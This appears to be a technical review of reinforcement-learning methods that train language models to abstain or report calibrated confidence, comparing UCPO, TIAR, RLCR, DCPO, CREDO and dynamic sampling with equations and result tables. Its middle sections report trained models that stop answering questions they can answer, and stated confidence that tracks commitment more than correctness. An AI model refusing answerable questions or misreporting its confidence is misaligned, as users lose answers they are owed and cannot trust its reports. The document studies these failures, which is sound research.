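The proposed method, UCPO, normalizes right and wrong answers separately from uncertain responses. An uncertain response gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor that rises with the share of errors and falls as uncertain responses become common. In a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one uncertain response, the factor is 0.69 and the uncertain response gets an advantage of about +1.10. With six right answers and one wrong one, the uncertain response still gets +0.13, so the method slightly rewards uncertainty even on questions the model usually answers correctly.

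| Accuracy on answered mathematics questions | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.6% | 20.1% |
| Best fixed reward | 77.7% | 24.9% |
| UCPO | 79.6% | 28.5% |

After this training, Llama expressed uncertainty on 39% of the mathematics questions, but more than 70% of its answers to the rest were still wrong. The training avoided the extremes of always answering and always abstaining, but it did not teach the model to recognize which questions it could not answer.

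UCPO also discards every group that doesn't contain both right and wrong answers. This removes the groups that drive the abstention trap, but also those that would best teach the model to express doubt when it is consistently wrong. For example, a group with seven identical wrong answers and one "I don't know" produces no update. The model has to learn to express doubt from questions it sometimes gets right and then apply this to questions it never gets right.

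Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep such groups and strengthen their signal. They compute the usual advantages from the three-outcome reward, then add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that were right. An abstention's advantage therefore rises by 1 if every attempt was wrong and falls by 1 if every attempt was right. They present agreement among the responses as a sign of confidence, but the formula uses only correctness, so seven identical wrong answers lead to the same adjustment as seven different wrong answers.

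Adding the bonus after normalization does not change the advantages of right and wrong answers. When Pan and colleagues added it to the reward instead, it raised the group's mean reward on hard questions and weakened the training signal for rare right answers. Average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the plain three-outcome reward.

The evidence that the method improves abstention is weak. It had a better abstention score than the plain reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, and fair coin flips would do at least that well about 36% of the time. A smaller bonus with a weight of 0.3 did worse than either no bonus or the full one, which looks more like noise than a real effect. Each version had one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. Given how much identical runs differed when Feng and colleagues measured admissions of failure, a difference this small could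 easily disappear if the training were repeated.

### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, took a simpler approach and trained a separate model for each level of risk. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They set the penalty λ for a wrong answer to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, and gave abstentions a reward of 0. They used Dr. GRPO, so a larger penalty does produce larger advantages.

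| Penalty | Answering pays above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | almost no abstention, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.50, 0.67 or 0.83 | under 2% wrong, with abstention on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 0.91 | under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | abstention on everything |

The results in the middle rows are the most encouraging in this line of work because the models abstained mainly on the hard puzzles. But they also abstained on some puzzles they could solve. The accuracy of the model trained with a penalty of 1 rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question after each abstention. The model trained without a penalty got about 82% right. An abstention from these models is therefore closer to "this attempt didn't work" than to "I don't know", which is still useful to a person who can ask again.

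They also tried stating the penalty in the prompt, without training. Eleven frontier models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, and on grade-school math the rate stayed close to zero even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

### When a model refuses questions it can answer

The collapse at a penalty of 20 could be the correct response to the reward, since a model that is never 95% sure should abstain on everything. But Che and colleagues show that a model can also stop answering questions on which it is far above the threshold for answering, and that a KL penalty does little to prevent this.

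Their analysis treats the choice to answer as a switch. Let *p* be the chance that the model attempts an answer and *v* the logit behind it, and let $v_0$ be the logit of the reference model. On a question the model gets right with probability *q*, the gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket is the average score for answering, and the last term is the KL pull toward the reference model, with weight β. The KL term inside the bracket grows as the model moves away from the reference, as developers generally expect, but the factor in front multiplies both parts. That factor falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the reward gradient and the KL pull both weaken as the model stops answering.

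On an easy question, the reward part of the bracket is positive and favors answering, so the fading factor alone can't explain a collapse. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that are all necessary in their model:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The questions share parameters, and the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones has a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model takes during training, rather than a threshold that someone applies afterwards.

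With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 0.82. Answering a question with a 95% chance of success then earns 0.73 points on average, and answering one with a 25% chance loses 3.13. If 80% of the questions are the harder kind, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question. Training therefore moves a parameter that affects all the questions toward abstaining, even on the easy ones. If each question had its own logit, the model would settle close to the correct threshold.

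This failure looks like steady improvement on the training curve, because the average reward rises from well below zero toward zero as the model stops answering.

To test the theory, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The mixture was 80% questions the model got right 15–35% of the time and 20% questions it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They used RLOO, so standard-deviation normalization can't have caused the result.

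On 500 easy questions held out from training, the model's median chance of answering fell in all three runs from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

The control makes this experiment convincing. In three paired runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the size of the reward gradient on a fixed batch was zero in the collapsed runs and 108 in the control. The KL gradient in the collapsed runs was below 0.0000000002.

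A single run with Qwen2.5-7B showed that the collapse need not be permanent. Given the option to refuse, the model initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median chance of answering the easy questions collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, longer than most developers would continue such a run. The median recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered.

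Sampling extra prompts to replace the groups that give no learning signal doesn't prevent the collapse, according to their analysis. They propose having the model always answer and report a confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

### Which training questions make the reward work

Che and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the success of *TruthRL* and *TIAR*. Both used a penalty of 1, which normalization doesn't distort. This penalty also makes it easier for answering to earn a positive average reward, particularly with search results or selected questions. They add that a rising average reward in a run of ordinary length would not rule out a slow collapse.

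The published results allow a rough check of whether answering earns a positive reward on average. The next table covers the three-outcome runs of *TruthRL* and *KARL*, all with a penalty of 1. The starting score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers before training.

| Run | Starting score | Right, before → after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL*, Qwen, with search results | +10.6 | 49.0% → 50.4% | 32% |
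| *TruthRL*, Llama, with search results | +5.3 | 48.8% → 56.6% | 24% |
| *TruthRL*, Llama, without | −4.4 | 40.1% → 38.7% | 45% |
| *KARL*, Llama | −16.6 | 38.7% → 34.9% | 54% |
| *TruthRL*, Qwen, without | −17.4 | 30.6% → 24.9% | 66% |
| *KARL*, Qwen | −21.5 | 23.0% → 11.9% | 83% |

Accuracy rose in the two runs where the model started with a positive score. It fell in the other four, and the drop was larger when the starting score was lower. This supports the idea that the balance of the training questions matters. However, some of the lost accuracy is an intended effect of the reward, and search results give a model more room to improve.

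The table also shows that a negative starting score doesn't always lead to total collapse. Four runs started below zero, and all four models still answered some questions. *KARL* reports a total collapse with the smallest batches. A run with batches of 64 takes four times as many steps over the same data as one with batches of 256, so some of the other runs may have ended before they collapsed.

Che and colleagues' experiments were also harsher than most real training. They used a penalty of 4.5, chose the mixture so that answering would lose points, and reduced abstention to a choice at the first token. They did not test a reasoning model that writes at length before deciding whether to abstain, which would have more information about the particular question by then. Both of their models come from the Qwen2.5 family. The experiments show that collapse can happen to a model that knows the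 answers, but not how often it happens in practice.

If the training questions are too easy, the model abstains too rarely. When *KARL* trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked as well as the standard mixture, but only with the two-stage method, whose first stage protects the model from the trap.

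A plain three-outcome reward is therefore a reasonable choice when the penalty is close to 1, the model gets more of the training questions right than wrong, and it already abstains on some of those it gets wrong. For a larger penalty, the developer needs easier questions or a method that doesn't treat abstention as an action. In either case, the average reward is a poor guide to progress. The developer can check progress better by setting aside questions the model reliably gets right when forced to answer, and tracking how often it still chooses to answer them.

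## Can a model learn to state its confidence when its answers agree?

A model can learn to state its confidence when its answers agree if the reward scores the stated number and that number varies across samples. But most models start out stating nearly the same high number every time. Computing the confidence from the model's internals, instead of sampling it as text, avoids this problem, but then software has to show the uncertainty to the reader.

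### Scoring the number as well as the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and then states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

When eight responses share an answer but state different confidences, a correctness-only reward scores them all the same, while RLCR scores them differently. Training with RLCR then favors confidences closer to the model's real success rate, as in the earlier example with 0.95 and 0.60, as long as the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues left that division out.

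The correctness term is there to stop the model from cheating. With the squared error alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly states 0.3 loses 0.21 points on average. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0. With the correctness term, a model that honestly reports its success rate *q* earns

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

on average, so a better answer always pays more. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for any bounded proper score, given a large enough weight on correctness. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so no weight is large enough. At a weight of 1, for example, a model with a success rate below about 27% would gain by getting even more answers wrong.

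They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with 32 responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The other runs used 15,000 math problems. Each arrow in the table points from the result of correctness-only training to that of RLCR.

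| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other benchmarks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| mathematics | three mathematics benchmarks | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| mathematics | five other benchmarks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

The calibration error of the correctness-only models is almost exactly their error rate (0.37 at 63% accuracy, for instance), which means they stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every answer, right or wrong.

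Some of the gap could come from how the researchers asked for confidence, but most of it came from the reward. They got the correctness-only model's confidence by appending a sentence to its finished answer, while the RLCR model had been trained to write an analysis first. When they told the HotpotQA-trained correctness-only model to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

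A separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66) and ranked mathematics answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR did better on both measures, but its ECE was still large (0.21 to 0.25), and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

### A test in which every outcome is shared

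None of those results shows how much the model learned from groups whose answers agreed, since the mixed groups also contributed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of groups that agreed. It studies agents that act over many steps in two kinds of text game, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and in a simulated online shop, WebShop. At each step the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed.

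In the offline experiments, Hathidara recorded attempts by an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and cut each recording at some step. The model then generated eight versions of the next step, each with a stated confidence. All eight had the recorded attempt's outcome as their label, so the calibration part of the reward could differ within a group of eight only if the stated confidences differed. The rest of the reward was for matching the recorded action and following the format.

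The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. On WebShop, the same training without a calibration term reached only 0.56. This is good evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence from a group whose outcomes are all the same.

However, the gains overstate what the agent learned about its own prospects. A simple predictor that used only how far the attempt had gone and how long the output was had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the part of stated confidence that those two quantities explain, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments. The untrained model's AUROC was near chance after the same adjustment, so the two quantities don't explain all of the gain.

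The choice of advantage also mattered. In two pairs of WebShop runs with a reward for ranking, RLOO reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88, while GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68. The difference in baselines alone would change the advantages only by a constant factor. If the GRPO runs also divided by the standard deviation, as the standard algorithm does, that division is the most likely cause of the gap, but Hathidara's formula for the online runs doesn't include it. The form of the score mattered much less, and even the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, gave an AUROC of 0.84. That result doesn't justify using the absolute error, because AUROC measures only how the confidences are ordered, and a model can exaggerate them considerably without changing their order.

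In further experiments, the agent trained on its own live attempts at ALFWorld. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of task success. Most of the improvement came from recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. When a model's answers to a question agree, they are all correct or all wrong, so the model needs to recognize hard questions rather than tell good attempts from bad ones.

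### When the stated numbers agree too

If all eight responses give the same answer and state the same confidence, RLCR gives them equal rewards, so the group again provides no training signal. Damani and colleagues found that their trained model usually stated similar confidence when it analyzed the same answer repeatedly. They count this consistency as a merit, which it is in a finished model, but at the start of training it's a problem if the stated confidence is wrong, because equal rewards don't correct it.

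Wang and colleagues argue in their study of confidence priors that training usually starts in that position. Fewer than 5% of the responses from three untrained models stated a confidence below 0.5. Even if that 5% were spread evenly over questions, only about a third of groups of eight responses would contain at least one of them.

They also work out how slowly a rare number gains ground. Treat the choice of confidence as a choice among fixed values $c_1, \dots, c_K$, where the model states $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and *J* the average over all the values. The gradient on the logit of $c_i$ is

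$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

For squared error, the bracket is at most 1 in absolute value, so the gradient is at most $\pi_i$. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on one kind of question but states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the rest. The gradient toward 0.30 is about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, or 25 times as large. The correction therefore gets weaker as the model's responses concentrate on the wrong confidence, which is the same problem that rare abstentions have.

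When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model still gave only a few different confidence values per question. They conclude that the model was shifting probability among these values until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. On MinervaMath, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

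The paper's benchmark results favor RLCR more than this account suggests. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model and 0.73 after correctness-only training. RLCR therefore taught the model something about which answers to doubt, despite the flat training curve. Concentration seems to slow this learning rather than prevent it.

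One remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each training question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. If it always gets the question wrong, every response gets a target of 0. Supervised learning doesn't need the samples to differ, so it can correct an error that all 50 responses state with 95% confidence, whereas GRPO would get no signal from that group.

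About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equally many examples for each target value, so that training covered the whole range. They trained the confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answer only on correct ones, to avoid training the model to repeat its mistakes.

They then ran five confidence-training methods with and without this stage: RLCR, DCPO (described below), ReDoubt, CoCA and C3RL. Each arrow shows the effect of adding CalibSFT.

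| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

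Every number improved, and average accuracy rose by more than a percentage point. But the supervised stage can't replace reinforcement learning. On its own, it lowered ECE on the other tasks from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.61.

The stage also helped when the model had to state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which is closer to an ordinary hedge than a two-decimal probability is. With RLCR, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.74 to 0.80.

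### Making the report mandatory

Che and colleagues arrive at a similar reward for a different reason. They show that abstention can collapse when it is an action the model takes during training, so they propose that the model always answer and always report a confidence. The developer later chooses a threshold and hides answers whose confidence falls below it.

They argue that the gradient can't die in this design. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is right and *c* the reported confidence. The slope of the expected Brier reward is

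$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\,E\bigl[1-(z-c)^2\bigr] = 2(q-c)$$

When the model reports 0.95 and the true rate is 0.3, the slope is −1.3, no matter how rarely the model has reported anything lower. But the slope for the abstention switch includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Penalizing movement away from the original report also does little harm. With a quadratic penalty of weight 0.01, the best report is only 0.5% of the way from the true rate back to the original report.

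Che and colleagues' proof applies to a confidence number that the model computes, which training can nudge from 0.95 to 0.94. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a model that writes its confidence as text, because each number is then a separate action, and the model has to sample "0.30" before training can reinforce it. This is why the gradient vanishes for rarely stated numbers in Wang and colleagues' analysis but not in Che and colleagues' proof.

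Their proposed reward is

$$r = \alpha z + 1 - (z - c)^2$$

and they argue that the weight α on correctness must exceed 1. RLCR uses a weight of exactly 1 (the extra constant changes nothing). At that weight, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0 under RLCR, and so does a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. If a model has learned to state 0 on questions it always gets wrong, its first right answer there brings no reward. A group of eight with one right answer would be silent. At a weight of 2, the right answer would earn one point more than the others.

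Damani and colleagues' theorem is still correct, because the average reward, $q^2$, rises with every gain in accuracy. But the slope of that reward, $2q$, is zero where the model is always wrong. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since the signal disappears completely only when the model reports a confidence of exactly 0. Giving correctness a weight above 1 prevents this and has little downside.

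Che and colleagues first compared the two designs in a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. When the model had a strong internal signal of its own accuracy, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions. The model that learned to abstain answered none, while the one with a mandatory report answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had caused abstention to collapse, with a correctness weight of 2. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. At the end of a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of easy questions cleared the threshold, accuracy was 94% and the Brier score was 0.05.

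In all these runs, the confidence came from a linear probe, not from the model's written output. The probe is a small trained formula applied to the model's activations after the model has processed the question. The results show that the probe can be trained to predict when the model's answers are reliable. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confidence expressed in words.

### Keeping the confidence out of the answer's way

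RLCR applies one combined advantage to the whole response, so a poor confidence estimate can lower the advantage that good reasoning gets. DCPO, which Ma and colleagues propose, gives the reasoning and answer an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence gets a separate advantage, based on how far the stated number is from a target. This target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the group's accuracy. With equal weights and two right answers out of eight, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one.

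When all the answers are wrong, the reasoning gets no gradient, but the confidence still does if the stated numbers differ, since the target for all of them is 0. However, DCPO measures the distance to the target by absolute error and then divides by the group's standard deviation, and both steps reward exaggeration. Intermediate targets reduce this effect in a mixed group, but in a unanimous group the target is exactly 0 or 1.

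In Ma and colleagues' tests, removing the split raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258 and lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3%. Targets based on group accuracy alone gave an ECE of 0.209, probably because they don't distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question.

Two later papers, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), use both RLCR and DCPO as baselines for their own methods. Together with the earlier studies, they provide four comparisons on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same training problems. The benchmarks differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Each cell gives accuracy on mathematics and the ECE of stated confidence.

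| Source | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Ni and colleagues | 60.2%, 0.339 | 53.9%, 0.105 | 58.8%, 0.139 |

RLCR improved calibration in all four comparisons. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.1 percentage points to a loss of 6.3, so the effect seems to depend more on the implementation than on the reward. DCPO preserved accuracy better in three of the four but failed to improve ECE in one. Ni and colleagues report larger accuracy losses, 9.9 points for RLCR and 5.0 for DCPO, but they compare against a model that doesn't have to state its confidence. Asking that model to state its confidence lowers its accuracy by 3.6 points without any further training.

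### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR and DCPO still regularly used only a handful of confidence values. On coding problems, the DCPO model gave half of its answers its highest confidence value. A developer who wants to show only the most trustworthy quarter of answers therefore can't set a threshold that selects them.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and never needs to sample a number. At a fixed place after the answer, it compares the logits $z_H$ and $z_L$ of the two tokens and computes

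$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

The trainer moves *c* directly toward a target *t*, the same kind of mixture as in DCPO, by minimizing the squared error. The slope of that error with respect to the difference between the logits is

$$2(c - t)\,c(1-c)$$

This expression is calculated for each response without comparing it with the others. If eight responses share a wrong answer and all have a confidence of 0.95, each still contributes a slope of 0.09 toward lower confidence, whereas RLCR and DCPO learn nothing in this case. The slope shrinks near certainty, to about 0.002 at a confidence of 0.999, so even this design is slow to correct a model that starts out extremely confident.

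In one run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. The highest AUROC among the text-based methods was 0.85, averaged over three runs. On the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, CREDO's accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR.

CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs from the model's confidence, which accounts for about three points of its accuracy on mathematics. This weighting can't help with answers when the group's answers are all right or all wrong, because it multiplies an advantage of zero.

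Fan and colleagues also recomputed the baselines' confidence, without retraining them, by averaging over the probabilities of the digits the model might have written. For the model trained only on correctness, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86, while ECE barely changed. So correctness-only training had left a fair amount of uncertainty in the digit probabilities, and sampling a single number hid much of it.

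Ni and colleagues go further and estimate confidence with a separate four-layer network, the companion. They run ordinary GRPO and save the model's hidden states, the activations behind each response, along with the grader's labels. They then train the companion on this data to predict whether a response is right. Because the companion learns from labels and not from advantages, unanimous groups are as useful to it as mixed ones. Training it can't lower the model's accuracy because the two networks are separate.

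On five mathematics benchmarks, the companion had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.90. The same network did slightly worse (0.120 and 0.87) when it was trained only on new samples from the finished model, perhaps because the finished model makes fewer mistakes that the network can learn from.

The most relevant comparison is with agreement itself. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the degree of agreement as the confidence. On mathematics this ranked answers as well as the companion did. They then moved to factual questions, on which neither the model nor the companion had trained:

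| Confidence on five factual benchmarks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.322 | 0.74 |
| RLCR | 0.354 | 0.67 |
| DCPO | 0.483 | 0.62 |
| Companion, trained on correctness | – | 0.73 |
| Companion, trained with group accuracy | 0.104 | – |

Average agreement was 63%, but only 31% of the answers were right, so agreement was far too high as a probability of being correct. It still ranked the answers about as well as any other measure. The companion's confidence estimates were much closer to the actual accuracy.

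The companion runs outside the model and needs access to its hidden states. Ni and colleagues point out that it doesn't improve the confidence the model itself states. Someone who reads only the model's reply sees the same unqualified answer as before.

### Does stated confidence measure correctness at all?

A more basic objection is that a model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran had not told the models about this choice when they stated their confidence.

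Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence predicted its later choice and the correctness of its answer. Across four models without reasoning and two benchmarks, confidence labels always predicted the choice better than correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. The difference was usually as large for numerical confidence. Confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options showed no consistent difference between the two. It also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

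Confidence could predict well whether the model gives an answer even if it is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, because the model may simply give every answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model gave the answer but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. The same gap appeared in four reasoning models.

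If this is right, stated confidence is least informative when a model's sampled answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is presumably quite likely to stick with it, and a stated confidence of 95% may reflect only that tendency.

The best reply is that Kumaran studied released models without further training, not models trained with a reward for accurate confidence. Such a reward depends on how well the stated confidence predicts correctness, and training with it improves that prediction. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.50 after correctness-only training and 0.69 after RLCR. On mathematics, it was 0.73 after correctness-only training and 0.86 after CalibSFT and RLCR together. Kumaran also names training objectives as a way to tie confidence more closely to correctness.

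These gains don't show that the gap has closed, because the model's stated confidence might also have become a better predictor of commitment. The gains are also limited outside mathematics, where the best AUROC in Wang and colleagues' tests was 0.74. Kumaran's results give developers who can read the model's probabilities or hidden states a reason to prefer those to its stated confidence.

Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, and this changed how often the model later abstained. If stated confidence and the decision to abstain share an internal state, training a model to state accurate confidence might also improve its choice of when to say "I don't know", without any reward for abstaining.

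## Do dynamic sampling and other repairs of silent groups help a model express uncertainty?

Dynamic sampling and similar repairs mostly help a model learn to answer correctly, and there is little reason to expect them to improve how it expresses uncertainty. Dynamic sampling discards silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. Other methods give the answers in these groups nonzero advantages, but this can't teach a model to hedge unless hedged and unhedged answers get different advantages.

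### How dynamic sampling works

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced dynamic sampling as part of a training recipe for mathematical reasoning. A group of G responses stays in the batch only if

$$0 < \text{number of right responses} < G$$

The trainer keeps only mixed groups. It discards the rest, draws new prompts, and generates G responses to each until the batch is full. In the main experiment, a full batch held 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Without the refill, fewer groups would contribute to each update as the model learned to answer more of its training questions correctly in all G responses, and the gradient would become noisier.

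Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024 after ordinary GRPO. Four changes to the recipe raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

Later comparisons found smaller benefits. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that, with the same number of updates, adding dynamic sampling to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 32.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 49.9% to 49.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight improved the training objective but not accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's right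 responses and leave only worse ones. The rule in *DAPO* can't do this because it keeps or drops whole groups.

### What it costs

Suppose a trainer samples responses to one question until it has seen both a right and a wrong one, and each response is right with probability *p*. If the first response is right, the wait for a wrong one averages 1/(1 − *p*) further samples. If the first is wrong, the wait for a right one averages 1/*p*. The expected total is

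$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

Dynamic sampling draws a whole group of $G$ responses at a time and moves to another prompt if the group is silent. If every prompt had the same success rate $p$, the trainer would generate an average of $G/(1-p^G-(1-p)^G)$ responses for each group it keeps.

| Chance of a right answer, *p* | Samples needed to see both outcomes | Responses generated per kept group of eight |
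|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 104 |

The sampling requirements are the same for success rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. If the model never gets a question right, no amount of sampling is enough.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, dynamic sampling needed about three to five times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates, and generating responses took about half the time of each training step. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest responses largely determined how long generation took.

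GRESO, which Le and colleagues also tested, saves compute by using the training history to predict which prompts will produce silent groups and skipping them before generating any responses. With equal numbers of updates, it did no better than dynamic sampling, reaching 32.4% and 49.0% accuracy for the two models. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward questions of medium difficulty, and instead adapts how many responses it draws for each prompt.

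### What happens to hedges and abstentions

Under a correctness-only reward, discarding silent groups does no direct harm because they would have given no reward gradient. But the batch is refilled with questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, so it contains almost no consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time and the right one otherwise, fewer than 1% of its eight-answer groups survive the filter. Training on a surviving group usefully teaches the model the right answer, but doesn't teach it to doubt the wrong one.

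Every group that dynamic sampling keeps contains a right answer, so any abstention in it has a negative advantage. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups are silent for one model. At that rate, refilling the batch raises the number of mixed groups per update by a factor of about 1.8, and the average push against abstaining in each update grows by the same factor.

The filter also cannot reinforce an abstention that the model never samples. Skipping prompts in advance, as GRESO does, may make this worse, because the model then has fewer chances to abstain on the questions it always gets wrong.

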